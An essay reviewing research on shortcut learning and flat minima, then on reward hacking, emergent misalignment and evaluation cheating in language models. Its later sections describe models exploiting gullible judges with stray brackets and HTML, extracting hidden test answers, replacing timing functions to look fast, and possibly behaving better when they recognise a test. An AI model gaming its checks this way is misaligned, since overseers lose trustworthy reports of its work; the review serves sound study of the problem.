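In real data, a spurious cue rarely holds for every example. If a few training pictures show ducks on lawns, a network that identifies ducks by the water around them has to memorize those pictures to fit them. Each memorized exception reduces the volume of parameter space that the solution occupies, so with enough exceptions the intended rule should occupy more volume.

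The parameter counts allow a rough illustration. Suppose that shape is the intended rule and colour the shortcut, and that storing each exception costs 20 parameters. That figure is an assumption, not a measurement. The two solutions then cost the same when

1,200 + 20 × exceptions = 17,600

which gives 820 exceptions. With fewer, colour plus a list of exceptions is cheaper than shape. With more, shape is cheaper. The table shows how many exceptions colour can have before each of the other cues becomes cheaper, for different costs per exception.

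| Parameters per exception | Scale | Shape | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 680 | 3,280 | over 54,000 |
| 20 | 170 | 820 | over 13,500 |
| 100 | 34 | 164 | over 2,700 |

The number of exceptions matters as well as their share. If 1% of the images are exceptions, a training set of 50,000 contains 500, and relying on colour is still simpler than relying on shape. A set of 100,000 contains 1,000, and relying on shape becomes simpler. A network can therefore rely on a cue when trained on a small dataset but not on a large one, even if the cue is equally reliable in both.

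The illustration is fragile because, at the tipping point of 82,000 images with 1% exceptions, the 1% error allowed in measuring the parameter counts would cover all 820 exceptions. It also uses parameters as a substitute for volume without a measured conversion between them.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, develop a formal version of this trade-off. They treat learning as compressing the labels of N examples. The cost of a rule p is the number of bits needed to describe it, L(p), plus the extra bits needed to correct its predictions:

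cost(p) = L(p) + N · D(p)

D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label, compared with the best possible predictions. An exception therefore costs bits because the rule predicts it badly, so the network doesn't have to store it separately. An ideal learner switches from the shortcut to the intended rule when the number of examples exceeds

N = (L_intended − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_intended)

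If every duck is on water, both rules predict equally well, so the denominator is zero and no number of pictures from the same lake leads to a switch.

More data can also lead a learner to adopt a shortcut. Suppose each photographer leaves a faint mark on the images, and the mark predicts the label slightly better than the animal's shape does. Learning many different marks requires a more complex rule, so an ideal learner that favors simplicity ignores them when it has little data. With enough data, the better predictions outweigh the extra complexity, and the learner adopts the marks. In Marty and colleagues' terms, the intended rule wins only within a window of dataset sizes.

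The theory was tested on handwritten digits with a colour cue and with small watermarks that a network would have to memorize. The networks reportedly switched between cues in the same order as an ideal compressor.

### Exceptions in trained networks

Wolnitza and Dellen tested the effect of exceptions by giving 23% of their images the wrong scatter while leaving the symbols correct. The exceptions led a network with 100 hidden units to learn the harder rule, and it classified 85.0% of images correctly from the symbols alone, up from 33.3%. It still used the easier rule too, classifying 77.4% correctly from the scatter alone.

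Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, found that even many exceptions may not be enough. They laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 image and varied how often the texture matched the object's class. They then tested two image networks on images whose texture and object belonged to different classes. The table shows how often the networks named the object or the texture, before and after one more pass through data in which the texture was a highly reliable cue.

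| Texture matches in training (%) | Object, before (%) | Texture, before (%) | Object, after (%) | Texture, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.5 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 82.7 |
| 25 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 1.7 | 94.1 |
| 50 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| 75 | 8.8 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 99.4 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

With ten classes, a 10% match means the texture carries no information. At a 50% match, half the images were exceptions, yet the networks chose the texture more than three times as often as the object. They had learned little about the objects, recognizing only 30.5% of them even when the texture was useless. Exceptions probably can't push a network towards the intended rule before it has learned that rule.

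The outcome changed when Park and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on fixed features, mostly from pretrained networks. With a 75% match, these classifiers named the object for 44.9% of the conflicting images and the texture for 29.3%. With a perfect match, they named the texture for 85.5%. When good object features already exist, the intended rule is easier to learn, and fewer exceptions are enough to favor it.

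One more pass through the shortcut-rich data largely erased the benefit of earlier training with an uninformative texture. After 48 passes, every network classified all the conflicting images by texture. The networks' earlier solutions were not stable enough to persist under further training once the shortcut became reliable.

Adnan and colleagues also varied the share of even digits with the white patch from 50% to 100%. They speculate that when 80–90% have the patch, networks recover some ability to generalize but can no longer find the best solutions after discovering the shortcut.

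### Memorizing the minority

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied exceptions in two common image datasets. Waterbirds places photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. The background usually matches the type of bird, and *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) gives the correlation in the training data as 95%. CelebA contains photographs of faces. The task here is to recognize blond hair, and the spurious cue is gender, so blond men are the exceptions.

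They gave each group of images the same total weight in training, so that a model couldn't reach a low training loss while ignoring the rare groups. They then increased the size of the models and measured worst-group error, which is a model's highest error rate on any group.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error (%) | Worst-group test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest | 12.4 | 25.6 |
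| CelebA | Large | 0 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds | Best small | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds | Large | 0 | 42.4 or more |

Average test error fell as the models grew, but worst-group test error rose sharply. The large models fitted the exceptions perfectly in training but failed on new images of the same kind, which suggests that they relied on the cue and memorized the exceptions. A small model couldn't memorize them, so it had to find a rule that worked for every group.

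The large models could also have learned the intended rule and memorized whatever it left unexplained. Sagawa and colleagues use a linear model to explain why they didn't. In their setup, each example has the intended feature, the spurious cue and many random noise features. The model can memorize an example by putting a large weight on that example's noise pattern. With enough noise features, these patterns barely overlap, so memorizing one example hardly affects the others.

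Gradient descent on this model tends towards the solution with the smallest weights that separates the classes by a fixed margin. Sagawa and colleagues prove that a model can follow the cue with

‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min / σ²

while any model that uses only the intended feature has

‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ · n / σ²

Here n_min is the number of exceptions, n the total number of examples, σ² the size of the noise patterns, and the γs are constants. The intended feature is noisy, so a model that relies on it has to memorize a fixed share of all the examples. A model that follows the cue has to memorize only the exceptions, so it needs smaller weights when exceptions are rare.

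The theorem for large models covers only extreme cases, with at most one exception in 2,001 examples. The same effect appeared in simulations where 10% of the examples were exceptions. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of the largest models levelled off at about 55%.

Scimeca's parameter counts concern cues of different difficulty, but Sagawa and colleagues assume that the two rules are equally easy to learn. Their result adds a second advantage for the shortcut, because the intended rule can have exceptions too. In the illustration with 20 parameters per exception, colour needs fewer parameters in total until it has 820 more exceptions than shape. If colour fails on 1,000 of 50,000 images and shape fails on 500 because those images are blurred, the difference is only 500, so colour still needs fewer parameters. If shape fails on a larger share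 of images than colour does, colour keeps its advantage however much data of the same kind is added.

Removing training data can lower worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues discarded images from the larger groups until all groups were equal in size, so that the cue no longer predicted the label. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training images. A large model trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on the full set, and its average error was also slightly lower.

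Later work suggests that networks partly separate the spurious cue from the examples that don't follow it. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that a small set of neurons is critical for fitting these minority examples but has little influence on the majority.

A network that follows a spurious cue may also have learned most of the intended rule. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks trained on Waterbirds and affected by the background still reached a worst-group accuracy of about 94% on test images with the background removed, only slightly below that of a network trained without backgrounds. A shortcut solution and an intended one can therefore differ mostly in how the last layer combines features that both networks contain, which leaves less reason to expect a large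 difference in sharpness.

### Does favoring flatness reduce reliance on cues?

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found that SAM helps networks learn several features at once. If shortcuts are flatter than intended rules, SAM might have been expected to make networks rely more on shortcuts. They trained networks with SGD or SAM, then trained simple classifiers on each network's last-layer representations, each to recognize one feature. The table gives these classifiers' error rates in percent. The "easier" feature is the one with the lower error after SGD training.

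| Dataset | Easier feature: SGD | Easier feature: SAM | Harder feature: SGD | Harder feature: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9 | 8.7 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | 11.7 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| FashionMNIST-MNIST | 5.8 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM made the harder feature easier to read from the network on all four datasets, although the gains on Waterbirds and FashionMNIST-MNIST were small relative to the variation between runs. But the harder feature isn't always the intended one. On Waterbirds it is the background and on CelebA it is gender, both of which Sagawa and colleagues treated as spurious cues in their experiments.

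The error rates also show what information a network's features contain, not which feature its own classifier uses, so the experiment doesn't test whether SAM makes the original classifier rely less on the cue. With better features, designers can still get a more reliable classifier by retraining the last layer on balanced data.

Springer and colleagues attribute the improvement to changes in how the network learns features, rather than to flatness. They built a small task in which either of two cues predicted the label perfectly. A straight boundary could separate the classes using the first cue, while the second arranged them in spirals. SGD learned the straight cue and represented the spiral poorly. A version of SAM that perturbs only the last layer learned both. It spread the influence of the training examples more evenly and reduced the effective step size for features the network had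 already learned well. Either effect alone improved the representation of the spiral cue, and together they matched the full benefit of this version of SAM.

This mechanism could work differently when the cue has exceptions. Baek and colleagues, studying wrong labels, found that SAM's reweighting in a linear model gives more influence to examples the model already fits well. In a dataset with a spurious cue, those are mostly the examples that follow the cue, so the exceptions would lose relative influence. Whether SAM reduces reliance on the cue would then depend on whether the network can learn the intended rule from the examples that follow the cue alone.

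Experiments on step size give more direct evidence that shortcuts are not always flatter. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that large step sizes made networks more robust to spurious cues across a range of datasets and architectures. If shortcuts were always flatter, larger steps shouldn't lead training away from them, because larger steps keep gradient descent out of more of the sharp solutions.

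Barsbey and colleagues emphasize a different mechanism, in which networks trained with large steps make confident mistakes on exceptions to the cue. A confident mistake has a high loss and a large gradient, so it strongly pushes the network away from using the cue. They also cite earlier work in which the loss became steadily sharper along directions that represent spurious features, until training reduced the weight of those features.

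These findings may be compatible with the flat colour solutions that Scimeca and colleagues saw. Their cues had no exceptions in the training set, while 2.5% to 10% of the examples in Barsbey and colleagues' main datasets contradicted the cue. A shortcut solution could be flat when the cue fits every example and become sharper as the network has to fit more exceptions. To test this, researchers could vary the share of exceptions and compare shortcut and intended solutions at the same training loss.

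## Reward exploits in language models

A language model can exploit its reward without giving correct answers, whereas a network that follows a spurious cue still has to label its training examples correctly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a proxy reward scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well.

Training maximizes J(φ), the average proxy reward over prompts and the answers that a model with weights φ gives to them. Sharpness here means how fast J falls when the weights are perturbed. If an exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour, there may be no pair of finished solutions with equal reward to compare, and the extra reward may outweigh any disadvantage from sharpness.

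### Three kinds of exploit

Different exploits probably sit in minima with different geometry. The expectations below are inferences from the earlier results on memorization and shortcuts, not findings about language models.

Suppose a language model judges the captions that a network writes for the duck pictures. One odd string of 20 tokens gets full marks, but the same string with one wrong token gets zero. If the network gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it produces the whole string 82% of the time. If a perturbation of the weights lowers each probability to 0.9, it succeeds only 12% of the time, so we would expect a sharp maximum. However, the same string works for every picture, so the network can learn to write it regardless of the picture. If it gives every token a probability very close to 1, small perturbations may hardly matter.

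A model that writes programs can pass tests by writing programs that return the expected outputs for the tested inputs. If the model has stored those outputs in its weights, it is a memorizing solution, and we expect each stored answer to reduce the solution's volume without adding much to its average curvature. But if the model can read the expected outputs from a file, it only needs a general procedure for finding and copying them, which may be simpler than solving the tasks.

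A judge may also give higher scores to answers that are long or that flatter the user. To exploit this, the model only has to make all its answers longer or more flattering. This uniform shift resembles the colour cue that image networks tended to use, and the solutions that relied on colour sat in flat, wide minima. We therefore expect that selecting for flat minima would do little to prevent this exploit, and might even make it more likely.

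### From flat weights to an accurate reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often correspond to sharp maxima of the proxy reward. They propose steering training towards flat maxima, where they expect the proxy to be more accurate. Their argument has three steps:

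1. Gradient regularization favors flat maxima. Instead of J alone, training maximizes J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖², where ∇J is the gradient of the expected score and γ sets the strength of the penalty.
2. Flatness in the weights implies robustness in the answers. A maximum counts as flat if no change to the weights up to a given length lowers the expected score by more than a small amount. Since changing the weights shifts the answers, the proxy reward can't be very steep around the model's typical answer. This limits how often the model produces "sharp pairs", which are two answers within a distance δ of each other whose proxy rewards differ by more than K.
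3. Sharp pairs imply an inaccurate proxy. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, two answers within δ differ in true reward by at most Lδ. When K is larger than Lδ, the proxy exaggerates the difference in every sharp pair.

Ackermann and colleagues measure accuracy with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. In this model, the probability that people prefer answer a₁ to answer a₀ is σ(R*(a₁) − R*(a₀)), where R* is the true reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The Bradley–Terry loss measures how badly a reward predicts such preferences. For the proxy, it exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

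2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P(sharp pair)

With K = 3 and Lδ = 1, the factor in front of the probability is about 0.098. If 10% of the pairs are sharp, the proxy's excess loss is at least 0.0098. If no pairs are sharp, the bound is zero, but the excess loss can still be large. Flatness therefore removes one source of error but does not guarantee an accurate proxy.

This measure of accuracy can also miss an error in the judge that the model exploits in every answer. Suppose the judge adds two points to every flattering answer, and the model has learned to flatter in all its answers. The two points cancel when we compare any two of its answers, so the error doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs.

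The proof requires strong assumptions. It treats answers as points in a continuous space, scattered around a mean with a fixed Gaussian spread, and assumes that changes to the weights can move this mean in any direction. The proxy reward has to be smooth, and the true reward can't change abruptly between nearby answers. Language models choose among discrete tokens, so Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between answers by their meaning. A wrong answer with extra brackets is then very close to the same answer without them. If only the version with brackets fools the judge, the proxy reward changes sharply between two nearby answers.

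The assumption about the true reward is harder to defend in mathematics, where two solutions may differ only in the last digit but only one is correct. Ackermann and colleagues concede that one could see the true reward in such tasks as nonzero only for a single correct answer, which would violate the assumption. The intended behaviour could then also have a sharp maximum.

They also warn that gradient regularization may favor maxima that are flat but wrong. If a proxy reward has such maxima, the method could cause reward hacking, and monitoring the gradient during training could be misleading. They didn't observe this in their experiments and know of no proxy rewards with such maxima. But if the expectation about length and flattery is right, those habits would be natural examples.

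### Sharpness while learning to summarize

Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness directly in one experiment, in which a language model with about a billion parameters learned to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward and labeled pairs of summaries, and a separate reward model trained on those labels served as the proxy. The researchers could therefore check the proxy's accuracy on the language model's current summaries.

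The researchers combined reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which keeps a model's output probabilities close to those of a reference model. The reference is usually the model from the start of training, but they replaced it at regular intervals with the current model, a step they call a reference reset. To estimate sharpness, they perturbed the weights 32 times at each checkpoint and recorded the largest fall in expected reward.

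After each reset, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss all declined, so the proxy was more accurate when the model was in a flatter region, as the theory predicts. But all three quantities followed the same training cycle, so this correlation doesn't show that flatness made the proxy accurate. If the 32 perturbations have random directions, they mostly measure average rather than worst-case sharpness.

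Resets improved the summaries of three of the four models tested. For the billion-parameter model, the share of summaries judged better than a reference summary rose from 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty to 78.1%. Weakening the penalty, whether from the start or gradually, didn't match this result. However, resets also keep the model close to the good region it found in the previous stage, and Ackermann and colleagues give this as the reason resets beat the gradual schedule.

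Another experiment varied the strength of gradient regularization in a model with half a billion parameters. Stronger regularization lowered the Bradley–Terry loss on the summarization task, and with strong enough regularization, the loss fell below its value at the start of training. This is better evidence that the method makes the proxy more accurate, but it doesn't show that lower sharpness is the reason.

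### A maths task with a gullible judge

In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K word problems. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5 for correctness. For comparison, they also trained the models with a rule that checks the final answer. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

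| Regularization | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 1.9 | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 55.5 | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0 ± 2.8 | 67.8 | 56.2 ± 1.0 | 75.7 |

Without regularization, training against the judge reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. The judge's scores for the smaller model rose sharply, but that model's true accuracy peaked early. Its answers contained excessive brackets and new HTML tags, so this exploit belongs with those that rely on brittle strings. The gradient norm increased as the exploit appeared.

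Gradient regularization did best in every column. It also helped with the rule, which leaves less to exploit, so part of its benefit may come from more stable training. But for the smaller model, it beat no regularization by 20.3 points with the judge and only 4.1 with the rule. Most of the gain with the judge therefore probably comes from avoiding the exploit.

The comparison with the KL penalty is less reliable. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either method for the maths tasks. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and used the larger, while the KL runs used the smaller. Only the figures for the 0.5B model are averages over several runs.

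Even the rule-based training rewarded the simple habit of following a format. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, but the formatting checks were worth up to 3. Without regularization, the smaller model concentrated on the formatting points and solved fewer problems. With gradient regularization, it followed the format slightly less well but gave more correct answers. If simple habits sit in flat minima, we might have expected regularization to favor formatting instead. But the researchers didn't measure sharpness in these runs, and they also wanted the model to follow the format.

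A related effect appeared on MATH, a harder set of problems. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of training, the unregularized model's accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularization, it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Here the unregularized model favored easy questions even though the rule for marking answers had no flaw.

### Why a finished exploit can look flat

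These experiments track the gradient or the sharpness during training, but they don't compare a finished exploit with a finished solution that does the intended task. This matters because the gradient can be large just because the model's behaviour is changing.

Suppose a single weight φ sets the probability p = σ(φ) that a model uses an exploit, and the exploit earns r more than the intended behaviour. The gradient of the expected score is then

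dJ/dφ = r · p(1 − p)

It equals 0.25r when the model uses the exploit half the time, but only about 0.01r when the model uses it 1% or 99% of the time. The magnitude of the curvature is also about 0.01r at both ends, so by either measure a model that almost always uses the exploit is as flat as one that almost never does.

The rise in gradient norm when hacking begins may therefore reflect only a rapid switch to a high-reward behaviour. Gradient regularization would make that switch harder, but it would also hinder an equally rapid switch to the intended behaviour if that brought a similarly high reward.

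The penalty can't eliminate a sharp exploit either. The gradient is zero at any exact maximum, however sharp, so the penalty is zero there too, and every maximum of J is still a maximum after adding the penalty. Real training takes noisy steps and rarely sits exactly at a maximum, so the penalty can still affect where training ends up. The maths experiment shows that discouraging large gradients can keep training away from an exploit, but it doesn't show that the exploit is sharper than the solution it displaced.

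To test whether exploits sit in sharper minima, researchers could take a model that uses the exploit and one that solves the problems, match their proxy rewards, and perturb both models' weights by the same normalized amount. If the exploit earns a reward that the other model can't reach, researchers would have to compare the models at a lower reward that both can reach.

### When the unwanted solution is more stable

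Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that an unwanted solution can be the more robust one. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a language model on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes it behave harmfully on unrelated questions too. These experiments mostly train on written examples rather than a reward, so the harmful answers aren't exploits. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning with reward hacking had the same effect. If a model can learn a narrow or a broad version of a bad behaviour, the geometry of the loss landscape may influence which one it learns.

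In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other domains didn't produce a model that gave bad advice only on medicine. When bad advice made up one sixth of the data, the model still became broadly misaligned. Reducing that share to one twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the rate of bad medical advice also fell below 5%.

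The researchers did get a narrow solution by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's answers in other domains close to the original ones. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. They trained narrow and broad solutions in three forms. One was a single vector added to one layer's activations. The other two were adapters of different sizes, which are small trainable matrices added to a model whose own weights stay fixed.

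To test stability, they replaced each trained vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random noise orthogonal to x. They then measured the loss on the bad medical advice. At every noise level and in all three forms, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow solutions also turned back into broad ones.

The broader and more harmful behaviour is the more stable one, which looks like the reverse of protection. But the broad solution also had a lower loss on the bad medical advice, even after the researchers rescaled both solutions to the size that suited each best, so this isn't a same-loss comparison. The narrow solution depended on the KL penalty, and without that penalty training could still lower the loss. Training could therefore return from the narrow solution to the broad one even if the narrow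 one wasn't sharp.

The noise test also depends on the adapter's size. If y is as long as x, the same ε moves a larger adapter further, and the narrow solutions typically needed a larger adapter to reach their lowest loss. With equal curvature, the loss would rise 2.25 times as much for an adapter 1.5 times as long. The gap could be smaller if the noise had the same absolute size for every solution.

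One of the researchers suggests in a comment that the broad solution fits better because the narrow model has to recognize medical questions before it gives bad advice, and occasional mistakes raise its loss sharply. If it gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 in 98% of cases but only 0.001 in the rest, its average loss is 0.24, compared with 0.16 for a model that always gives the answer a probability of 0.85. Another commenter doubts that language models would often fail to recognize a medical question, and the post includes no test of the explanation.

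### Alternative minima and brittle effects

Ordinary training might reach a narrow solution if the learning rate followed a different schedule. To test this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They then searched for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned on other questions.

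With only 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more, it shrank to about 1.5 to 4 points, so the larger gaps were probably noise. Runs with lower training loss generally had worse alignment scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs reached either the same minimum or different minima that all produced broad misalignment. They left measuring sharpness to future work. Changing the schedule also didn't change the starting model or the data, so the search covered only a small part of the possible solutions.

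Other results suggest that harmful datasets do not all lead to the same "broad misalignment" solution. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation averaged −0.73. That figure comes from groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer that gave the best result, so the relation for individual prompts is likely to be weaker.

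They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They then compared the directions in activation space associated with misalignment. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. The stability that Turner, Soligo and colleagues measured may therefore apply mainly to data in the form of advice.

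In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested stability by alternating between risky and safe financial advice. Their misaligned model became aligned again after 40 safe examples and seemed to stay aligned when the researchers returned to risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again, so the first result is weak evidence that the aligned solution was very stable.

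Rao and colleagues used only one base model, but their result shows how easily a difference in answer length can look like a difference in stability. The same problem could affect comparisons between exploits and intended solutions, because training with a judge that favors long answers would also produce models with different answer lengths.

### Cheating by deployed models

Companies train their most capable models on far more varied tasks than these experiments use. When METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. This suggests that sharpness does not reliably keep training away from exploits, since these models should otherwise rarely use them.

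METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR counts a solution as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored such solutions.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
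|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

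In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also found reward hacking by o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in about 1–2% of its test cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date*. In one case, o3 replaced the functions that measured a program's running time, so the program appeared extremely fast.

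Such methods can be general procedures, so the model does not need to store each test's answers in its weights. The weights might hold only broad skills in programming and searching, and a tendency to use them to exploit the scoring system.

These cases show that current training can produce models that exploit flaws in their tests, so any geometric bias in training doesn't prevent it. They don't show whether those models sit in sharp or flat regions. Outside testers see a model's behaviour but not how its training reward changes when its weights change. They also have no matched model that earned the same reward without cheating. A model's behaviour in a test may also differ from the behaviour that was rewarded in training. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

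Exploit rates also vary widely between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives results from the testing company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three models learned through gradient-based training, so a general bias of such training toward flat solutions can't easily explain a nearly eightyfold difference between them. Differences in rewards, training tasks and safeguards could explain it without any difference in sharpness.

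A low rate of reward exploits in a test doesn't show that a model has no tendency to exploit rewards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on OpenAI's safety documentation, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognizes a test for cheating might avoid cheating there and still cheat elsewhere.
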